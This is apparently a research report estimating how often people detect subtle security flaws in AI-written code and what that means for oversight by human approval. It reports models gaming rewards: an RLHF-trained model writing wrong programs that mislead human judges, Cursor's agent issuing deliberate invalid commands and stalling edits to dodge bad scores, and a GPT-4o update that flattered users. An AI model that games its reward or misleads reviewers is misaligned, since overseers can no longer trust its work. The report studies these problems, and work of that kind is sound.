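A writer also has to get every security choice right, while a reviewer searching for flaws succeeds by finding one. If a program requires 20 secure choices and the model makes each one correctly 97% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so almost half of its programs would have a flaw.

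Finally, users' programs may come from a weaker model than the one in the news. Even if the same strong model wrote and checked every program, somebody would have to pay for the computing used in checking.

### What the user still has to do

A tool makes a program safer only if somebody runs it, believes a correct warning and makes the right repair. Even a good tool can have a small effect, because the chances of success at each step multiply. In an invented example, if a user runs an analyser on half of their programs, the analyser reports 60% of flaws, the user believes 70% of correct warnings, and 80% of the repairs work, only about 17% of flaws get fixed.

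Zhang and colleagues tested the later steps by running analysers on popular Apache projects, discarding the reports they judged false, and sending 57 of the rest to the projects' developers. Each message explained the risk and included the tool's advice on how to fix it. The developers rejected 30 reports, agreed with 17 and didn't answer 10. They eventually accepted only nine of the proposed changes.

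Many of the rejections were probably right. In 16 cases, the developers said the code had nothing to do with security, for example because it used MD5 only to check whether two pieces of data matched. In ten others, the code was outdated or belonged to tests that no user would run. In the remaining four, the developers wanted to see a working attack. An AI reviewer that can build one could settle such cases.

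These developers knew what their programs were for. A person who had asked an assistant for the whole program might not know whether it used MD5 for passwords or for comparing files. They could ignore a real warning or waste time on a harmless one. False alarms make people more likely to ignore real warnings, because they stop trusting the tool. Chen, Liu and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found large numbers of false alarms made developers much less willing to use static analysers.

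Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini found that even a specific, correct warning doesn't always persuade people. Developers who agree with a warning may still not act on it. In eight of the 17 cases where the Apache developers accepted that there was a problem, they didn't fix it. For ECB, the analysers' advice was to replace the letters "ECB" with "CBC". But CBC needs a starting value, which ECB doesn't use, so making only this change could cause the program to fail with an error. A developer who then used the same starting value every time would remove the error but leave a different subtle flaw. Code that accepted any certificate was harder still to repair, because the developers had to obtain certificate files and configure their computers to use them.

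An AI assistant can now do much of this work, including running the analyser and rewriting the code. But in Surikov's results, about one automatic repair in five introduces a new type of warning, so the user may have to start judging warnings again.

A clean report is also easy to misread, because it makes a flaw less likely but doesn't mean that the program is secure. Suppose that 12% of programs have a flaw, and that an analyser catches 60% of the flawed ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Of 1,000 programs, 884 would get a clean report, and 48 of those would be flawed. A clean report would therefore lower the chance of a flaw from 12% to about 5%.

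### Libraries that make the safe choice

Another approach is to design libraries so that programmers and AI coding assistants get the secure version unless they ask for something else. The default keeps the flaw out of the code, so nobody has to notice it.

The TLS task that Mousavi and colleagues gave to 44 developers shows how much a secure default can matter. Nearly all the programs checked who had issued the certificate, which Java does by default, but none verified the hostname, which Java left to the programmer. The comparison is imperfect because the default check caused no errors in the experiment. If it had, more developers might have switched it off.

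Defaults can do harm on the same scale. Andersson and Monperrus describe crypto-js, a JavaScript library that turns passwords into encryption keys. By default, it used a single round of processing, which makes guessing passwords fast. Every programmer who relied on the default got weak protection, and their code contained no suspicious number for a reviewer to notice.

Go offers fewer choices than Java and safer defaults for many of them. Andersson and Monperrus say this can prevent some mistakes in choosing an algorithm, but that programmers then make other mistakes, such as misconfiguring a connection. For example, Go's library for secure remote logins turns off outdated ciphers, but the developers of the messaging system NATS turned them back on. In Traefik, a program that directs web traffic, a setting meant to turn on certificate checks turned them off.

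Safe defaults work best for choices that are the same in almost every program, such as how to hash a password, but they can't cover choices that depend on what a program is for. One engineer spotted a flaw in Gemini's code that let any user edit anyone else's profile. No library could have prevented it, because the rules for who may edit what differ from program to program.

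## How often would a non-expert catch a subtle flaw?

A programmer who isn't thinking about security would probably catch a subtle flaw in AI-written code 5% to 25% of the time. If somebody asked them to look for security problems, the rate might be 20% to 60%. Nobody has measured the rate for people who can't read code, but it is probably below 5% unless something prompts them to look. These ranges are judgements based on small studies of different flaws, and the figure for people who can't read code is an extrapolation.

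### People who build software without reading code

Most people in the earlier experiments could read code, even if they knew little about security, but many people who now make software can't. They describe an application in ordinary language, try out what the AI builds and ask for changes, a practice called vibe coding. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025 for accepting AI-written code with little inspection, and people now use it for almost any programming done by talking to an AI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that vibe coders include professional developers and people who can't program, and that the non-programmers may struggle to identify vulnerabilities in what they build.

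Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders: 54 people with no programming training, 54 novices and 54 professionals. Among the untrained people, 46% never coded without AI, and almost a third had used it to build web or mobile apps. All three groups were about equally aware that AI-written code can look correct and hide deeper problems, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it. The only people who said they never check were untrained. Untrained people were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

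Practice writing code may explain much of this. The three groups no longer differed significantly once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for how much people coded without AI and for how long and how often they had vibe coded. People who wrote more code themselves checked the AI's code more often.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, collected 518 first-hand descriptions of vibe coding. Many people skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI. Both studies rely on people's own accounts, and neither tested whether anyone could find a flaw. Such accounts can be misleading, as they were for the developers who copied code from forums.

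### A test with business users

The closest test of what non-programmers notice was about data analysis, not security. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development with no professional programming or data science experience. An AI had written and run code to answer eight questions about a TV company's sales. Participants never saw the code. They read a plain-language explanation of it, which the researchers had checked for accuracy, and listed any shortcomings. Every task came with a note that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

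The ten participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five participants noticed. In another, it looked for the best levels of advertising and other factors but considered only the range the company had already tried. None of the participants noticed, though seeing this problem takes no technical knowledge.

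Clearer explanations may help with simple flaws. In a second survey with 18 new people, Virk and Liu broke the explanations into separate steps. Eight of nine noticed that the AI had tested only one price, but only four of nine noticed when the explanation also listed alternative methods for each step. With groups this small, both differences could be due to chance.

Non-programmers would probably do worse with security flaws. The business users overlooked things the AI had left out more often than things it had done wrong, and many subtle flaws are omissions, such as a missing salt or hostname check. The business users also knew something about marketing, whereas someone who reads that a program "stores each password as an MD5 hash" has to know that MD5 is fast and why that matters. But people may examine their own application more carefully than an imaginary company's sales figures.

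### Flaws that reached the public

Several vibe-coded applications have exposed their users' data, and in the best-documented cases outsiders found the flaw.

Lovable is a platform that builds web applications from prompts. The applications often store their data with an outside service, Supabase, and a visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database. Rules called row-level security should limit which rows each visitor can read or change. Missing rules are a subtle flaw. The application still works normally because its own pages request only the right rows, but an attacker can edit a request to ask for every row.

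In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes doing this in March 2025 to Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. Palmer obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). Both worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable. An engineer at the software company Palantir independently found the same problem and extracted home addresses and personal debts.

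The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed some exposed data. The 10.3% also doesn't show how many builders overlooked the flaw, because others may have noticed missing rules and added them, and some sites may have had no private data. Amateurs weren't the only ones to get this wrong. A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, yet two months later Palmer could still add a record there falsely marked "paid".

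Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but according to Palmer, it checked only whether a rule existed, not whether it worked. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the official record of the flaw, notes that Lovable disputes the flaw because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. Palmer believes many of those customers didn't know they were exposing anything.

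Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar problem in early 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had vibe coded it, and the security company Wiz found the flaw in a simple outside review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More*. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a misconfigured Supabase database that let outsiders read and change all the platform's data, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. The site sent the database key to every browser in its code. Supabase makes such keys public by design, as Palmer notes, so the fault was probably in the access rules. Nagli, of Wiz, told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. The flaw was still there when Wiz looked, but that doesn't show that Schlicht couldn't read code.

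#### A random sample of applications

Famous incidents can't show how common such flaws are, so Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. From these, they randomly chose 200 publicly accessible web applications. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates. After further checks by AI, two researchers reviewed the remaining candidates and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

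Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average was about six. In 64% of the applications, people could reach data or functions that should have been off limits to them.

Some of these flaws would have been easy to notice. One login page accepted any password, and its code contained a plain-English comment about adding the password check later. The builder could have discovered this by reading the comment or typing a wrong password. Deng and colleagues traced 50 of the vulnerabilities to unfinished work of this kind. Another 100 came from repairs that weakened a protection to get something working, much as the developers had turned off certificate checks to get rid of an error.

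The 91% is a rate for whole applications, which typically had thousands of lines of code, so it can't be compared with the chance of missing one flaw. It also leaves out flaws the builders had already caught and fixed. People who publish their code may also know more about programming than the typical vibe coder.

#### Counting reported vulnerabilities

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists publicly reported vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. By 24 March 2026 it had found 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical, in 46,831 security advisories. New cases rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that nobody had tracked such cases before the project, so there is no earlier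 count for comparison.

In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao of the project calls the total a lower bound because the researchers often can't tell whether AI wrote the code. For example, OpenClaw appears to be heavily vibe-coded and has more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. The list also leaves out unreported flaws. The rise could come from more AI-written code, more people searching for flaws, or both.

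### The detection figures side by side

The next table lists results from experiments in which people had a chance to notice a flaw. The last column gives exact 95% intervals, which show how much chance could affect the result in a small sample. For example, one of 22 developers is 5%, but the interval runs from about 0% to 23%. If the true rate were 23%, a group of 22 would include at most one such developer only about 2.5% of the time.

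| Study | Who looked, and at what | Told about security? | What counted as noticing | Noticed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Reviewers: personal details in a log | No | Identified the flaw | 1 of 33 | 0–16% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Reviewers: passwords hashed with MD5 | No | Identified the flaw | 7 of 33 | 9–39% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Reviewers: negative number of days | No | Identified the flaw | 14 of 66 | 12–33% |
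| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Reviewers: SQL injection | No | Identified the flaw | 52 of 80 | 54–75% |
| *From Preventive to Reactive* | Engineers: code from Gemini | No, but they had just discussed it | Caught a problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned | 2 of 14 | 2–43% |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Developers: their own TLS code, written with Copilot | Knew it would be judged | Disagreed that their code was secure | 1 of 22 | 0–23% |
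| Mousavi and colleagues | Developers: their own OAuth code, written with Copilot | Knew it would be judged | Disagreed that their code was secure | 2 of 22 | 1–29% |
| Fulton and colleagues | Programmers repairing code: ECB | Asked to find and fix problems | Identified the flaw | 3 of 40 | 2–20% |
| Fulton and colleagues | Programmers reading code: ECB | Asked to comment on bugs and vulnerabilities | Identified the flaw | 11 of 37 | 16–47% |
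| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Reviewers: personal details in a log | Asked to look for problems | Identified the flaw | 19 of 41 | 31–63% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2022 | Reviewers: passwords hashed with MD5 | Asked to look for problems | Identified the flaw | 25 of 41 | 45–76% |
| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Reviewers: negative number of days | Warned before a second look | Identified the flaw on either look | 21 of 66 | 21–44% |
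| Braz and colleagues, 2021 | Reviewers: SQL injection | Warned before a second look | Identified the flaw on either look | 65 of 80 | 71–89% |
| Virk and Liu | Business users: only one price tested | Warned of mistakes, not about security | Listed the flaw | 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| Virk and Liu | Business users: only familiar levels tested | Warned of mistakes, not about security | Listed the flaw | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

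The intervals account only for chance, but the difference between these flaws and the ones a user will encounter matters more. Unprompted reviewers found one flaw 3% of the time and another 65% of the time, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

### The estimate

The 65% for SQL injection should carry little weight, because current models mostly avoid that flaw. The other three figures for unprompted reviewers are between 3% and 21%, and two of the 14 engineers who used Gemini (14%) caught a problem. A range of 5% to 25% covers most of these results.

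The Copilot study gave a similar result. Only three of its 44 developers (7%, with an interval of 1–19%) disagreed that the code they had written with Copilot was secure. This is a loose measure, because developers can doubt their code without finding a flaw in it.

People catch more flaws when they are asked to look for security problems or know there is one. In the reading tasks, again leaving out SQL injection, they found between 30% and 61% of the flaws under these conditions. In the online quiz by Oh and colleagues, 41% of participants found one flaw and 18% found the other. The programmers who repaired code did worse, finding ECB only 8% of the time, but they were mainly trying to make the tests pass. A range of 20% to 60% seems reasonable for programmers who are looking for security flaws.

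Any estimate for people who can't read code is an extrapolation. They can learn of a subtle flaw only by trying something unusual, getting a warning or asking for an explanation. Suppose one in ten asks about security, the same share as the two of 20 students who tried to protect passwords without being told to. Suppose also that half of those who ask recognise the problem from the answer, like the business users who noticed that the AI had tested only one price. The detection rate would then be 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

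Both inputs are probably too high. The students were studying computer science, and the price flaw was relatively obvious. The AI's answer would also have to mention the security flaw, and Copilot's reviews often didn't. The rate is therefore more likely between 0% and 5%.

People who can't read code might do better with a warning and an accurate explanation in plain language. The business users caught the two flaws in the table 0% and 50% of the time. Finding a security flaw usually requires knowledge they wouldn't have, so a rough guess is that they would catch 0% to 30% of them.

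| Who looks | No mention of security | Asked to look, or warned |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers without security training | 5–25% | 20–60% |
| People who can't read code (extrapolation) | 0–5% | 0–30%, with a plain-language explanation |

### What could make the true rate higher or lower

Some users will do better than these estimates. People may be more careful with software that holds their own customers' data, and they can return to it many times. They can also find some flaws without reading code, for example by typing a wrong password or checking whether one account can open another's records. A tool that gives clear warnings would move more people into the right-hand column of the table.

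The amount of code also suggests that users would catch flaws less often in ordinary use than in the experiments. The experiments by Braz and colleagues used about 140 to 160 lines of code, while the median application collected by Deng and colleagues had 8,254 lines in 100 files. A reviewer may never reach the flaw in an application that large.

The estimates for programmers also assume that they read the code. If a programmer catches 20% of flaws in the code they read, but reads only half of what they accept, they catch 10% overall. Some of the untrained people surveyed by Fawzy and colleagues never check.

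The choice of flaws may also make the published rates too high. For their 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues wanted flaws that were neither too easy nor too hard to find, because researchers learn little from a test nobody can pass, but real software can contain harder ones. As models get better at avoiding familiar mistakes, a larger share of the remaining flaws may also be unfamiliar ones like the negative number of days, which most reviewers missed even after a warning.

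### What a detection rate means for accepted code

Suppose a share *p* of an assistant's programs have a flaw. The user rejects a share *d* of the flawed programs, which is the detection rate, and a share *f* of the secure ones, which is the false alarm rate. The flawed programs that the user accepts make up p(1 − d) of the total, and the secure ones make up (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that an accepted program is flawed is therefore

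p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The flaw, detection and false alarm rates in the next table are illustrative. The 40% flaw rate is from the low end of the tests that gave models tasks with a security risk.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that accepted code is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 39.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
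| 10% | 20% | 42.9% |

If a user never rejects secure code, catching 10% of flaws lowers the risk that accepted code is flawed only from 40% to 37.5%, and catching half of them lowers it to 25%. To lower it to 5%, the user would have to catch about 92% of flaws, more than any group in the table of experiments did.

When the detection rate (*d*) and the false alarm rate (*f*) are equal, the user's acceptance carries no information about whether the code is secure. The odds that accepted code is flawed are the original odds multiplied by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*). If both rates are 10%, the multiplier is 1, and accepted code is flawed as often as unchecked code. If the user rejects secure code more often than flawed code, perhaps because the secure version looks more complicated or runs more slowly, accepted code is flawed more often than the assistant's output overall. Without tests on secure code,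 we can't tell how close real users come to either case.

When fewer programs are flawed, the user's checking makes a smaller absolute difference. Scans found flaws in about 12% of AI-written files on GitHub. At a flaw rate of 12%, a user who never rejects secure code reduces the risk to 10.9% by catching 10% of flaws, or to 6.4% by catching half.

The formula also assumes that people reject every program in which they notice a flaw. Some people accept the code anyway, as in the experiment where almost a third of the developers who got a warning still used a weak suggestion. If a user notices the flaw in half of the flawed programs but accepts a third of those anyway, the effective detection rate is 33%.

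A whole application may also have several flaws, and the user has to catch all of them to make it secure. Deng and colleagues found an average of about six per application. A user with an independent 50% chance of catching each flaw would catch all six 1.6% of the time. With a 10% chance, the user would catch all six in one of every million applications.

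## What follows for supervising AI through human approval?

When someone approves AI-written code, we learn that it seemed to work and looked acceptable to them, but very little about whether it is secure. Companies still use approval to decide which code to ship, and some use it to train the models that write the code. This training does little to remove flaws that people miss. In one experiment, a model trained on a stand-in for human approval wrote incorrect programs that people found harder to recognise as wrong. The experiment tested incorrect programs, not insecure ones, so its relevance to security is uncertain.

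### Supervising work that people can't fully judge

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described it as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) described it as supervising systems that may be better than us at most of the skills a task needs.

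People who approve AI-written code can lack the knowledge or the time to check it. A shop owner who asks an assistant for a login page doesn't know enough to check how it stores passwords. A security engineer could check that, but doesn't have time when there are hundreds of changes to review.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes three ways to help people judge AI output. In AI critique, another model points out problems. Amplification breaks a hard task into parts that a person can judge. In debate, AI systems argue for competing answers and a person decides between them. Each replaces a hard judgement with an easier one. The shop owner can't evaluate a line of code that calls MD5, but might understand a critic's explanation of why a fast hash is bad for passwords.

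The owner still has to decide whether to believe the critic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers with access to an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful help.

*Comprehension Audits* also reports that no leading AI company is documented as using these methods in production. OpenAI's automatic code reviewer comes close. It reviews every proposed change inside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

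### Two uses of approval

One function of human approval is to decide which code gets used. In most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. Someone working alone with an AI assistant makes the same decision less formally, by keeping the code or asking for another version.

Developers can also use human approval to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different responses, each response gets a number called a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's ratings, usually through a second model trained to predict them.

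Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses its customers' decisions directly. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how they trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

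0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions that users have more than a 25% chance of accepting. The actual reward also depends on other factors, such as the size of the suggestion. After this training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can train a new version on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In a trial on users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. A subtle flaw would not affect either measure until somebody found it.

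Much training for coding models bases rewards on automatic tests instead of people's reactions. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model works on a real project and its reward depends on hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. Like human reviewers, these tests can miss security flaws. Unless somebody has written a test for the attack, a secure solution and an insecure one receive the same reward.

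### How training treats a flaw that nobody sees

Suppose a model can write two versions of a login page that users can't tell apart. One stores passwords with a slow, salted hash and the other with MD5. Users accept each version 80% of the time, so both earn 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 under Cursor's simplified formula. Training then doesn't favor either version, so the model keeps using MD5 as often as it did before. Meanwhile, it gets better at what users do notice, such as whether the page works and how tidy it looks.

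If users notice MD5 in 10% of cases and reject it, they accept the flawed version 72% of the time and its reward falls to 0.47. Training now favours the secure version, but only slightly.

Users can also reject the secure version for reasons unrelated to security. For example, it may need an extra library that doesn't always install. One student in the study by Yardim and colleagues had this problem with bcrypt. If the installation fails 15% of the time, users accept the secure version only 68% of the time, and its reward is 0.43. The MD5 version then gets a higher reward, so training makes the flaw more common.

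In general, approval pushes a model towards secure code only if people reject flawed code more often than secure code. As the previous section explained, a user's acceptance is evidence that code is secure only under the same condition.

#### What raters see

An experiment in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) shows how much raters might miss. In it, 18 software developers compared pairs of short programs. Three developers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority view. A correct choice scored one point and a tie scored half.

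| What differed between the two programs | Developers' score |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% |
| Speed | 74.9% |
| Security | 59.7% |

The developers rated 73.9% of the security pairs as equally secure, although one program in every pair had a vulnerability. Guessing at random between the two programs would have identified the vulnerable one 50% of the time. All the developers reported high or very high confidence in their security judgements.

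The percentages imply that, of 207 security pairs, the developers called about 153 a tie, chose the secure program in 47 and chose the vulnerable one in seven. When they saw a difference, they were right almost 90% of the time. Training a model on these judgements would push it weakly towards secure code, so training on approval may reduce some hidden flaws. But these developers were judging security and spent about nine minutes on each pair, far more thought than someone gives a suggestion they accept by pressing a key.

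Ratings can also reward things that only seem good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

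### When training made wrong programs more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this worry in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether training a model on something like human approval would make it better at programming or only better at winning approval.

The researchers had a small open model with 7 billion parameters solve programming problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem comes with about 34 tests on average, and they counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. This substitute agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people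 agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct answers. They didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
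| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems the model failed. The students also put in at least as much effort after the model's training, spending 558 seconds per program compared with 540 before.

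The trained model's incorrect programs often passed every test a student wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from the weak reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

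These numbers are a poor guide to current assistants. The model was tiny by today's standards, and a company would normally use more than two simple tests. The study had only ten students, and the evidence that their judgement got worse is borderline (p = 0.049). More thorough testing exposed the errors, so they were not subtle flaws in this report's sense. But the two-test reward was a weak check on correctness, while many rewards for coding don't check security at all.

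#### What later work adds

Newer reports show that rewards lead to unwanted behaviour in commercial coding tools too. Cursor's Composer team initially discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward.

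These examples, like the GPT-4o update, confirm that models can exploit gaps in a reward. But none involved hidden security flaws, and none included a comparison like Wen and colleagues' of how people judged a model's mistakes before and after training. All three problems also left visible traces, such as a model editing less and less code.

### Accidental flaws and selected flaws

A model can introduce two kinds of security flaw without intending to. Accidental flaws may arise because the model was trained on insecure code or lacked information about the program's purpose, and how easy they are to spot is unrelated to why the model wrote them. Other flaws, which we can call selected flaws, could become common because reviewers miss them.

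The user studies in the earlier sections all measured or imitated accidental flaws. Reviewers may catch a smaller share of flaws than those studies found if a model's training has already removed the kinds they tend to catch.

Suppose a model's programs contain 100 flaws that are easy to spot and 100 that are hard to spot. Reviewers have a 60% chance of catching each easy one and a 5% chance of catching each hard one. Each round of training removes the flaws they catch and leaves the rest.

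| Rounds of training | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Share that reviewers would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 21.3% |
| 2 | 16 | 90 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 86 | 8.8% |

The reviewers are as skilled at the end as at the start, but their detection rate has fallen by almost three-quarters. The code has become safer, with 92 flaws instead of 200, so a falling detection rate does not prove that training has done harm. Training would do harm only if it added new hard-to-spot flaws, as in the example where the MD5 version received more approval than the secure one.

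The two kinds are hard to tell apart from a single program. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to exploit rewards, notes that a program which passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward exploitation, since an honest mistake can produce the same result. Wen and colleagues could detect a change only because they compared the same model before and after training.

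### More code than people can read

Even skilled reviewers can't catch a flaw in code they don't read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double pull requests per engineer within a year. They roughly managed it, going from 21.2 to 44.3 a month per active developer. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

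Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

We can combine the shares with the growth in volume, assuming that they start from about the same date.

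| | Out of 100 pull requests before | Out of 310 pull requests after |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89 | 211 |
| A human reviewer's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more code than before, but the amount that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Both before and after, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing to mention.

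Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code about as much as human-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to have a human review and received about 9% more comments. This fits the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, where most of the 239 practitioners trusted AI-written changes less at first but described checking them in much the same way as human-written ones. The problem was that reviewers had too much code to check, whether AI or people wrote it.

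The company saw no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is reassuring about visible bugs, but developers wouldn't reverse a change because of a subtle flaw they hadn't noticed. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and others may have kept more human review.

Public projects show even less human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI, and the remaining 16% had a human reviewer.

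Most of this gap seems to come from differences between projects, not from AI having written the code. In projects with both kinds of pull request, a human reviewed about 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The person who directed an agent may also have read its code before submitting it, which would leave no review on GitHub.

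People also become less careful when they have to approve many things. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission to run a command, users approve 97% of the time, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate for commands could be reasonable because most are probably harmless, but when Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

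Those testers were judging commands, not reviewing code for flaws, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, the result suggests that asking for more approvals can make each one a weaker safeguard. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an AI agent is ready for use, warns that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance if reviewers can't do the checking. It treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

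### Won't better models solve the problem?

If models stopped writing vulnerabilities, it wouldn't matter that users miss them. Models can improve quickly on flaws that somebody measures. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a reward that includes a score for vulnerabilities. An empty program has no vulnerabilities and would get a perfect score, so the researchers also penalised large changes in code length and gave the highest rewards only to secure programs that kept the structure of a working example.

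Such training doesn't rely on human raters, so it can correct flaws that they never notice. But the model learns to avoid only the flaws that the scoring system can detect. The approach should work well for a broken hash function and less well for a mistake in the rules about who may edit which profile.

The improvement also has to keep up with the growth in the amount of code. If a company produces 3.1 times as many changes, the share with a flaw has to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number of flawed changes the same. In Veracode's tests, the share of flawed answers fell by only about a sixth between the first report and October 2026.

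### Can AI reviewers stand in for people?

AI reviewers don't get tired, and they may recognise common vulnerabilities better than people do. Several models from 2024 scored above 97% on the security pairs that developers found difficult. However, the pairs were easy for software in one respect, because the researchers had used automatic scanners to find the flaws and an AI model to repair them.

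The company that He and colleagues studied may even have caught more subtle flaws after it moved to AI review. Suppose human reviewers catch 10% of them and the AI reviewer catches 18%, the same rate as the weakest model in Airbnb's test of code changes. If their successes are independent, the fall in human review and the rise in AI review would together raise the detection rate from about 12% to about 21%, which still leaves almost four in five flaws undetected.

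Somebody also has to act on what the AI reviewer finds. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% from human reviewers. OpenAI's reviewer did better. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Developers may have had good reasons to ignore the other suggestions and comments.

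OpenAI deliberately lets its reviewer miss some problems so that it raises fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment should be worth more than it costs:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

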